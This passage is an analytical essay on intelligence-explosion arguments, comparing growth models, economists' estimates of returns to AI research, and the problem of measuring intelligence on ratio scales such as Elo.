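Felten concluded that the burden of proof lies with people who predict an explosion. Thorstad similarly argues that the hypothesis rests on undersupported growth assumptions. This seems a fair reply to the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, because a single plausible alternative defeats a claim of certainty. But it doesn't show how likely the alternative is. A logarithm isn't a cautious middle estimate either, since it implies that a designer 512 times as intelligent as another works only ten times as fast.

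### Roth's toy model and Christiano's reply

The computer scientist Aaron Roth reached a similar conclusion with a more general model in *Takeoff Speed*. In his model, research accumulates at a rate equal to the system's current intelligence, and intelligence is some function f of all the research done so far. The function f is the inverse of the difficulty function D, which gives the effort needed to reach a level of intelligence. Yudkowsky, too, had identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a mind gains by using its thinking to build better minds.

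Roth simulated several functions relating intelligence to accumulated research. If intelligence is proportional to research, it doubles at every step and has more than 300 digits after 1,000 steps. If it is proportional to the square root of research, it grows linearly, which matches quadratic difficulty. If it is proportional to research to the power of two thirds, it grows as the square of time. If it is proportional to the logarithm of research, it is still below 17 after a million steps.

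From these results, Roth argued that an exponential explosion requires no diminishing returns at all, which he thought unlikely and contrary to experience. He also noted that growth in the model is exponential only under an exact condition, just as the background section's equation gives exponential growth only when the growth exponent is exactly 1.

Christiano replied that Roth was mistaken to treat linear growth, in which each unit of research adds a fixed amount to intelligence, as the best case. He found it nearly as natural to assume that a constant amount of extra effort doubles efficiency. He wrote that a clever trick is more likely to make a system 10 per cent more efficient than to add one unit of efficiency, whatever the starting level.

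The two assumptions soon give very different results. If efficiency starts at 1, finding 73 tricks that each add 0.1 raises it to 8.3. If each trick instead adds 10 per cent to the current level, efficiency rises to about 1,050. If those tricks also take equal effort to find, difficulty is logarithmic and each doubling takes half as long as the last.

Roth called this "a simple point that I hadn't thought about", and accepted that multiplicative gains make linear feedback more plausible. He could have conceded more, because if each multiplicative gain takes the same amount of work, the feedback is stronger than linear, and intelligence in his own model becomes infinite at a finite date.

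However, the work needed for each improvement may not stay constant. If each 10 per cent improvement takes 10 per cent more work to find than the last, the extra work exactly cancels the gain in research ability, and doubling times stop shrinking. If it takes 21 per cent more, difficulty is quadratic again. The argument therefore depends on how fast good ideas become harder to find, so Christiano wanted to settle it with data. He pointed to semiconductors, where output had grown considerably faster than investment in research.

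It is also disputed whether gains multiply at all. *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear* concerns Philippon's finding that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by steady amounts instead of steady percentages. One participant cites a critique that found exponential curves fit better over longer periods, and that attributed the good fit of straight lines to recent data largely to assumptions about errors. Even a clear result would not transfer directly to AI, because an economy includes many activities that improve slowly or not at all. But the dispute is a reason to test whether progress is multiplicative rather than assume it.

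Christiano also objected that Roth's model leaves out the number of machines. In standard growth models, output depends on both technology and capital, and part of the output goes into making more capital. If technology stands still, the stock of machines grows exponentially. If technology improves even slightly as research accumulates, the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the model becomes singular. Diminishing returns to research slow the explosion but don't prevent it. Christiano thought that having to build machines might stretch the process from weeks to years.

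### Gwern's replies from complexity theory

Computational complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For NP-hard problems, no known method solves every case without an enormous increase in work as the problem gets larger. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. In his follow-up post, Naam listed it with quantum simulation and some kinds of protein folding, and thought that raising intelligence could well be exponentially difficult too.

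According to a comment on *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, designing circuits and managing a computer's memory both involve variants of the travelling salesman problem and of graph colouring, in which linked points must have different colours. Many of these variants are NP-hard, so an AI system trying to improve its own hardware and software could run into steeply diminishing returns.

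Gwern answers that complexity theorems usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, and that designers seldom need either. Programmers have solved travelling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities, and for a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world they found a route within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Average cases can also be much easier than the worst ones, and software engineers routinely use programs that solve large instances of NP-hard logic problems.

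This is a strong reply to the argument from circuit design, because a chip doesn't need the best possible layout to be better than the last chip. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which Gwern cites against Naam's example, gets around the difficulty of protein folding in another way, by predicting structures from patterns in known ones instead of simulating every atom. But we can't infer the shape of D(I) for designing minds from either example. Approximate methods can also have diminishing returns, and researchers may find the easy approximations first.

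Gwern's point about constant factors also has a limited effect. Complexity theory ignores how fast a particular computer or program runs, so two systems that face the same scaling can perform very differently. If better code and specialised chips make a system a million times more efficient, it can handle cases a thousand times as large on an N² problem, but only about twenty units larger on a problem where each extra unit of size doubles the work. In the growth model, a constant factor changes the length of every doubling by the same proportion. Progress may be much faster in total, but doublings that were getting longer will continue to do so.

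Some of Gwern's replies are about the consequences of greater intelligence rather than how hard it is to create. A chess program that scores 94 per cent against the best human player in single games would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem eleven times as clever, and people have 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern takes this as evidence that brains have always had diminishing returns, yet people have transformed the planet. These examples weaken the idea that a small gain in intelligence must have small effects, but they don't show that the next gain will come sooner.

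The strongest reply to Naam's ceiling is that an AI system can use more resources. Naam's calculation lets the effort available to a designer vary only with its intelligence. If difficulty rises with the square of the level and each designer starts from scratch, a designer at level 4 can't improve on itself with 16 units of effort, but with 64 it can build a system at level 8. It could get the extra units by working four times as long or by running on more computers. Gwern accepts that each doubling may then need steeply more computation, but sees no reason why a capable system should be limited to a fixed supply.

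William Hertling, another science fiction writer, replied to Naam in 2014. He agreed that there would be no sudden takeoff and gave the time needed for testing as a further reason. If the first human-level system occupied 10,000 computers and had to test 1,000 ideas, at twelve hours of training and testing each, one round of improvement would take 1.4 years. But such systems could become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, Hertling calculated, the system would need only 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. 10,000 computers could then run a large population of such systems, or run the same system up to 10,000 times faster.

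## Returns to research effort: when doublings speed up and when they slow down

Most recent versions of the doubling-time argument, like Hertling's scenario, rely on growing numbers of AI systems. Better software lets a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Economists had an equation for weighing extra researchers against the growing difficulty of research long before anyone applied it to AI. Under that equation, the argument depends on the sizes of two numbers.

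### Yudkowsky's neutrons and Bostrom's ratio

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains the returns on cognitive reinvestment by analogy to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile produced an average of k new neutrons by splitting atoms. The reaction would die away if k was below 1 and grow if it was above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut it down.

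Yudkowsky sorted opinions about AI in the same way. If returns are well below 1, machine intelligence fizzles, because each further gain takes exponentially more computing. If they are slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually, roughly as Hanson expected. If they are far above 1, intelligence explodes. He pointed to human evolution as evidence for the last case, since getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this comparison was "incredibly oversimplified".

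With a constant k above 1, however, growth is only exponential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wanted something faster in *Superintelligence* (2014), and he started from a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If a system's design effort doubles whenever its intelligence does, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Recalcitrance has to fall for each doubling to take less time than the last.

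Bostrom supposed that, before a system can do much to improve itself, people double its capacity every eighteen months with "roughly constant" effort. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the one before, so if the effort per doubling is the same, each unit must take half as much. Once the system contributes effort of its own, its intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. If people keep working and the system starts by contributing as much as they do, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

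Thorstad objects that both parts of this supposition are historically false. Research effort was not constant, since doubling chip capacity took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Doubling chip capacity is also not the same as doubling intelligence. He argues that with these corrections, Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

He is right that effort rose, but how much an eighteenfold rise weakens the argument depends on how much chips improved over the same years. Judging this requires an equation that includes both.

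### The Jones equation with AI researchers in it

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research raises productivity. Economists have since applied its central equation to particular technologies, including computer hardware. With A standing for algorithmic efficiency, it reads

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

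The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect a lower value because researchers duplicate one another's work, an effect known as "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish that are easiest to fool are caught first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. If β is 0, a team of fixed size raises efficiency by the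 same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage gains shrink. If β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too.

Human research teams therefore have to keep growing to maintain a steady percentage rate of progress. With AI researchers, progress itself enlarges the team. Suppose a company has a fixed amount of computing power, C, for running them. When efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many, so in suitable units

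L = CA

Replacing L in the Jones equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Everything in front of A is now constant, so this is the growth equation from the background section, with a growth exponent of

p = 1 + λ − β

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) = 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. When efficiency doubles, the larger workforce speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ, while the shortage of easy ideas slows it by a factor of 2^β. Extra chips, like any constant factor, don't change the ratio between one doubling time and the next.

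The table shows four cases, all with λ equal to 1 and a first doubling that takes two years. Efficiency starts at 1.

| β | Growth exponent p | Each doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings, in years | Efficiency after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 times as long | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | infinite after 4 years |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 2, 1.41, 1, 0.71 | infinite after 6.8 years |
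| 1 | 1 | the same | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 32 |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.19 times as long | 2, 2.38, 2.83, 3.36 | 14 |

The top row is Yudkowsky's original series, in which ideas never get harder to find. In the next row, they do get harder to find, and each doubling takes 41 per cent more work than the last. But the workforce doubles each time, so the doublings still shorten and the end date comes less than three years later. Diminishing returns therefore prevent an explosion only when β reaches λ. In the bottom row, each doubling takes about 2.4 times as much work as the last, so it takes longer even with twice the workforce.

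When λ is 1, β equals the exponent in the difficulty function, so Naam's assumption that designing intelligence is an N² problem implies that β is 2.

### Why economists measure r

Doublings get shorter if the return to research, r = λ/β, is greater than 1. This ratio is useful because researchers can estimate it without knowing either λ or β.

To see why, divide the Jones equation by A. The percentage growth rate of efficiency is then δL^λA^(−β). If that rate stays steady while research effort grows, the rise in L^λ must exactly cancel the fall in A^(−β). This happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so

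r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If efficiency doubles twice in the time that research effort doubles once, r is 2. We can estimate r from data on human researchers, and if AI researchers will face the same λ and β, we can use that estimate to predict what happens when they take over the research.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare two values of r. They assume that software is doubling every month when AI first takes over all AI research, and they ignore duplicated work. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, each takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days.

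But r determines only whether doublings get shorter, while the difference between λ and β determines how quickly they do so. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, uses default values for software of 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for β, so r is 1.25. Each doubling then takes about 95 per cent as long as the last, and the whole series takes eighteen and a half times as long as its first doubling. If λ were 1 and β were 0.8, r would still be 1.25, but the series would take less than eight times as long as its first doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the series would take about 37 years with the default values and about 15 with the higher ones.

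### What the historical record gives for r

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists, contains the best-known measurements. US productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, and the paper's own method gives 0.32. If AI research had returns that low and λ were 1, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the one before.

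The result for semiconductors is very different. The eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites comes from the same study and amounts to just over four doublings in 43 years. If chip capacity doubled every two years over that period, in line with Moore's law, it doubled between 21 and 22 times, so r is about 5. With λ at 1, β is then about 0.19, and Yudkowsky's series takes four years and eight months instead of four years. The assumption of constant effort was false, but correcting it hardly changes the result for chips. Thorstad's other point, that intelligence doesn't rise in proportion to chip capacity, weakens Bostrom's argument much more.

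Eth and Davidson quote similar figures for hardware, about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. They warn that both may be too high, because some of the improvement came from manufacturing experience and larger-scale production rather than research.

All of these ratios assume that extra research effort caused the progress. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found surprisingly little evidence for this in the US productivity data. Fitting the Jones equation with random fluctuations added gave an r of about 0.25, close to the original figure, but couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. Productivity and research effort had risen together so smoothly that 67 years of data were about as informative for separating λ from β as three independent observations. This weakens the case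 that ideas are getting much harder to find, but it doesn't support the opposite view.

Erdil and colleagues had better data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform, so the number of tests a day directly measures effort. They counted every gain of about 99 points in Stockfish's chess rating as a doubling of efficiency. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, which makes r about 2.4. Fitting the full equation to 255 observations gave an r of 0.8 instead, with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48.

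The first figure implies an explosion, and the second implies that each doubling takes about 6 per cent longer than the last. Dividing growth rates measures returns reliably only when effort and efficiency are both growing exponentially at steady rates. AI research is unlikely to keep growing steadily once AI systems do most of it, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring returns when growth isn't steady among the work still to be done.

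For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. They then estimated r with Bayesian statistics, starting from a very broad range of possible values and narrowing it with the data.

| Software | Improvement in efficiency | r from dividing growth rates | r from the fitted model | 90 per cent range |
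|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 55 per cent a year | 2.4 | 0.8 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | doubled every 9 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | doubled every 11 months | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | doubled every 2 years | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

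Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for logic-problem solvers excludes values below 1. The ranges are also reliable only if the number of published authors is a good measure of effort. In chess, where the data are best, the estimate is below 1.

Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision because it uses the same kind of machine learning as today's leading AI systems. But the computer vision figure measures the computing power needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to operate them. They cite an OpenAI analysis of image recognition in which the two fell at nearly the same rate, with training requirements halving every 16 months and operating requirements every 15.

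*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) then adjusts the estimate of r upwards. Improvements made after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. Measures of efficiency also miss new abilities, and counting those might double it again. The paper's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. However, the computing power available for experiments grew throughout the years studied, and it would not grow in an explosion driven by software alone. After allowing for this, the paper gives 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range. It also quotes Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

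Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, is closer still to the threshold, at 1.07 with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. He doubts that increasing the number of researchers is enough to drive research. The Jones equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In his own model, an explosion requires the returns on both efficiency and capability to be above 1, and AI systems must also take over new research tasks quickly enough. He estimates the return on capability at 3.45, well above 1, though its range also extends below 1. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all other factors combined. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress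 explode, compared with 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

These estimates are so close to 1 that nobody can yet say whether doubling times would shorten or lengthen. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that the evidence is inconclusive, but that runaway growth in software is plausible enough to prepare for.

Whether r is above or below 1 matters less for early gains than for later ones. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and λ is 1. A thousandfold gain then takes about eight months if r is 1.1 and fourteen and a half if r is 0.9, which is fast either way. A millionfold gain takes about twelve months if r is 1.1 but nearly four years if r is 0.9. In Eth and Davidson's more pessimistic example, where r is 0.7, software still improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months. They think this is roughly as fast as the leading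 AI systems improve today with the help of more and better chips.

The value of r won't stay the same forever either. There is a limit to how good an AI system a fixed stock of chips can run, and at that limit r would be zero because more research could not improve the system. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think the limit is close to the human level. They also point out that an explosion is more likely if AI takes over AI research early, because r will have had less time to fall.

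Steady exponential growth would need r to be exactly 1. This seems unlikely to happen by chance, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might bring it about by restraining AI research when it seemed too fast and loosening the restraints when it seemed too slow. Something similar happened in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many countries repeatedly tightened and relaxed their rules and, as a result, each infected person infected about one other for long periods.

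### Limits on parallel work

Even a firm estimate of r above 1 might not be enough to show that doublings would keep speeding up. In the Jones equation, λ is the same however many researchers there are. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers double the pace, whether the number rises from ten to forty or from ten billion to forty billion. The equation therefore implies that a company with enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any length of time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) calls this implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

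Trammell proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide their work and combine the results. An accurate simulator of a production line would be one such technology, since engineers could use it to test many changes at once. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is another. At any time, these tools let only a certain number of researchers work usefully in parallel, and raising that number also takes research.

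The outcome then depends on how quickly the limit rises. If it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than that but still outpaces the growing difficulty of research, the explosion still happens, but later. If it only just offsets the growing difficulty, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time.

With β at 0.5 and no limit on parallel work, the doublings in the earlier table add up to 6.8 years. If a limit applies from the start and rises in proportion to A^0.75, each doubling of efficiency allows only 68 per cent more researchers to work usefully. The growth exponent then falls from 1.5 to 1.25, and the doublings add up to 12.6 years. If the limit rises as A^0.5, every doubling takes two years, even though r is still 2.

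Trammell gives two reasons to expect such limits in AI research. Some calculations in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once without making any of them finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also need to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on which directions to pursue. AI systems have big advantages in coordinating, because new copies can start with everything the existing ones know and can share code and records of experiments without years of education. Trammell expects this to produce a large, one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, after which raising the limit would take further research.

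He also accepts that AI could speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers. AI systems might develop better judgment about which ideas to pursue, and unlike human researchers, they presumably wouldn't leave to start rival companies. Their thinking might eventually be more varied than that of human teams, though it is now much less varied. He remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

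If Trammell is right, historical estimates of r can count against an explosion but can't establish one. Where efficiency has grown more slowly than research effort, his model doesn't produce an explosion either. Where it has grown faster, the result also depends on the limit to parallel work, which hardly anyone has studied. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them, so past data contain little evidence about a limit that rarely applied. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The limit would be the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that point moves.

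### Several loops at once

Most of these calculations hold hardware fixed and assume that AI researchers improve only software. If they also improve chips, the two feedback loops together can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Suppose that software and chip design each have an r of 0.6. If research effort in both grows by 10 per cent a year, software and chips each improve by 6 per cent. Both improvements increase the number of AI researchers, which rises by about 12 per cent. This is more than the 10 per cent growth in effort that produced the improvements, so growth speeds up. In general, this happens if the values of r for all the loops add up to more than 1.

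Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill apply this rule to three loops. They put r at around 1 for software and about 4 for chip technology, after allowing for ideas that have already become harder to find. For chip production they expect a value clearly above 1, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and better robot technology adds to that. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, they think the chance of sustaining an acceleration is about 50 per cent for software alone, 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent for all three loops. These are rough judgments, and the loops could fail together. For instance, all three would be weaker if extra intelligence helped little with research.

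*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a full economic model, in which research in each sector can make research in the others more productive. It adds an economic feedback loop that Solomonoff's equations lacked, in which a more productive economy can pay for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

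In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, the model reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors. If the return on software research alone is close to 1, as several of the estimates above suggest, automating even this small share of other research can be enough to take the total past the threshold.

The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, which no company has achieved, so the six years are not a forecast of when a singularity will happen. According to the paper, bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

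Feedback loops can combine across companies as well as across sectors. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development with a number, similar to Yudkowsky's k, that measures the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which research gets harder. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. When companies learn from one another's improvements, the number can be above 1 for the whole industry even though it is below 1 for every company. A company that measured only its own feedback could therefore conclude that no explosion was under way even after the industry had passed the threshold.

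## What is being doubled: the missing unit of intelligence

Anyone with the data can check whether the number of AI researchers a company can run has doubled, or whether its software has become twice as efficient, because both quantities have obvious units. Intelligence has no such unit, so nobody can check in the same way whether a system has become twice as intelligent, although Naam and Chalmers both reason about intelligence in multiples and percentages.

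### Rankings, differences and ratios

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified measurement scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. Perrier's *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies his classes to AI. A leaderboard is an ordinal scale. It only ranks systems, so any other numbers in the same order would serve equally well. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful, but the zero point is arbitrary, so ratios depend on the unit. For example, 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as much" means the same thing in any unit. Training time and energy use are measured on ratio scales.

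Good's argument starts by ranking an ultraintelligent machine above every person at every intellectual task. This ranking needs no unit of intelligence, but to say that intelligence has doubled, we need a ratio scale, on which one level can be twice another.

IQ scores rank people against each other, so they don't provide a unit of intelligence that could be doubled. Testers convert each person's rank in the population into points on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 130 therefore means doing better than about 98 per cent of people. A score of 200 would mean being the best of about 76 billion people, some nine times as many as are alive, but it would not mean having twice the ability of an average person.

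Benchmark percentages have a different problem. A model that improves from 45 to 90 per cent has doubled its score but cut its errors by a factor of 5.5, from 55 to 10 per cent. If the test also included an equal number of questions that every model gets right, the scores would be 72.5 and 95 per cent, a gain of less than a third. Scores also stop changing when a test is much too hard or much too easy, which is why *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the basis of Epoch AI's capability index, treats accuracy as an S-shaped function of ability.

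A higher score can also mean different things. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, contrasts methods that report average performance with those that estimate mastery of a chosen set of skills, and notes that their results are not directly comparable. It may be impossible even to rank two systems if each is better at some tasks.

### Chalmers's proportionality premise

Chalmers needs ratios because his argument for an intelligence explosion depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one at least 10 per cent more intelligent again, and so on. If each generation gained 50 per cent, the twelfth would be more than a hundred times the human level.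 The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In his example, a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. These gains compound to a final level only about 21 per cent above the starting one.

Chalmers also concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure. Suppose three successive machines score 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. Each is twice as intelligent as the last, as the thesis requires. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, they score 10, 11 and 12, and the gains are 10 per cent and then 9 per cent. The thesis is false on this scale, though the machines are the same. Chalmers responds by allowing only measures that fit our intuitions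 about intelligence well enough. The choice of scale then depends on intuition, and people's intuitions about machines far more intelligent than themselves are unlikely to be much help.

He offers another version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires some capacity G, such as programming ability, that grows in proportion from one generation to the next. It also requires that a capacity H that people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning, eventually passes any given level if G rises far enough. The condition on H doesn't depend on the scale, as long as the scale has no upper limit. But the condition on G is still about ratios, so this version still needs a unit even though it doesn't have to define intelligence.

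Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is brief. He observes that a relatively small difference in design capacity, such as that between Alan Turing and an average human, seems to determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the pattern lasts through many generations. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design capacity. He says many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

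We could answer the second objection by defining intelligence as the ability to do AI research, as Naam did. But then a machine could become a thousand times more "intelligent" without improving much at anything else, and we would need separate evidence that gains in AI research ability carry over to other abilities.

### Chess ratings and Thorstad's wider case

The critics' best-known evidence is the graph on the Princeton CITP blog that led Felten to expect diminishing returns in machine design. It shows computer chess ratings from the 1980s to 2018 on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. Computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially over those decades, but the ratings rose in a nearly straight line, by about 50 points a year.

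Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured the relationship directly. Their chess records run from 1957 to 2019, during which the programs' computing power grew about a hundred-million-fold. Each tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 Elo points, close to the 200 that the engineers of Deep Blue had assumed when they planned the machine that beat Garry Kasparov. Differences in computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. The pattern was much the same in four other fields:

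| Field | Improvement with each tenfold increase in computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Weather forecasting, three days ahead | a third of a degree |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy score |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points in the drilling success rate |

Thorstad concludes from these results that exponential growth in computing leads "at best to linear improvements in intelligence-related tasks". He calls this the sublinearity of intelligence growth, because intelligence grows less than proportionally with the underlying technology. Exponential growth in intelligence would then require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

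Thorstad supports the point with transistor counts. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He asks anyone who accepts the figure to explain what they mean by intelligence and why an increase of that size would make a machine proportionately better at designing other machines.

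This is a good argument against treating faster hardware as greater intelligence, the fifth premise of the doubling-time argument. It is less effective against Chalmers, who relates intelligence to design capacity and makes no claim about transistors. Its own number is also questionable, because without a unit of intelligence we can't say whether the right figure for those fifty years is 33 million, thirty or three.

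### The same ratings on another scale

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord disputes the claim that chess programs have improved only linearly. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength in what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. On the Elo scale, 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

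strength = 10^(Elo/400)

Strength doubles whenever the rating rises by 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points. At 50 points a year, that takes about 2.4 years. Twenty years of steady progress at that rate looks different on each of four scales:

| Scale | Change over twenty years | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | up by 1,000 points | linear |
| Strength | 316 times as high | exponential, doubling every 2.4 years |
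| Computing power needed for the same gain, at 242 points per tenfold increase | about 14,000 times as high | exponential, doubling every 1.5 years |
| Expected score against the original program | from 50 to 99.7 per cent | levelling off |

Felten anticipated this objection. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) describes an alternative rating called ExpElo, which raises a fixed number to the power of the Elo rating. ExpElo predicts results as well as Elo does, and on this scale the same programs improve exponentially. Felten still considered Elo the natural measure because chess officials had adopted it to rate human players and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide.

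The classes don't settle the matter, since each is also 3.2 times as strong as the one below, so they are just as regular on Ord's scale. When a reader objected that any numerical measure of playing ability is arbitrary, Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess, but that other tasks had a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. Yet in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, he writes that AI error rates on such tasks tend to fall exponentially, so his preferred measure does not show linear progress there.

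Three of Thorstad's other fields have a further weakness as evidence, because their measures have fixed limits and so can't grow exponentially for long, however much the ability behind them improves. A protein score can't exceed 100, a drilling success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, and a forecast's error can't fall below zero. Even starting from zero, BP's drilling success rate could rise by 43 percentage points only twice.

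The critics' remaining claim is that returns are less than proportional. On the strength scale, a gain of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing means that ten times the computing makes a program four times as strong, so strength rises roughly as computing to the power of 0.6. This is still sublinear, as Thorstad says, but on this scale exponential growth in computing produces exponential growth in strength, at a slower rate. Thorstad himself mentions that AI scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction errors to the resources used in training, are also power laws.

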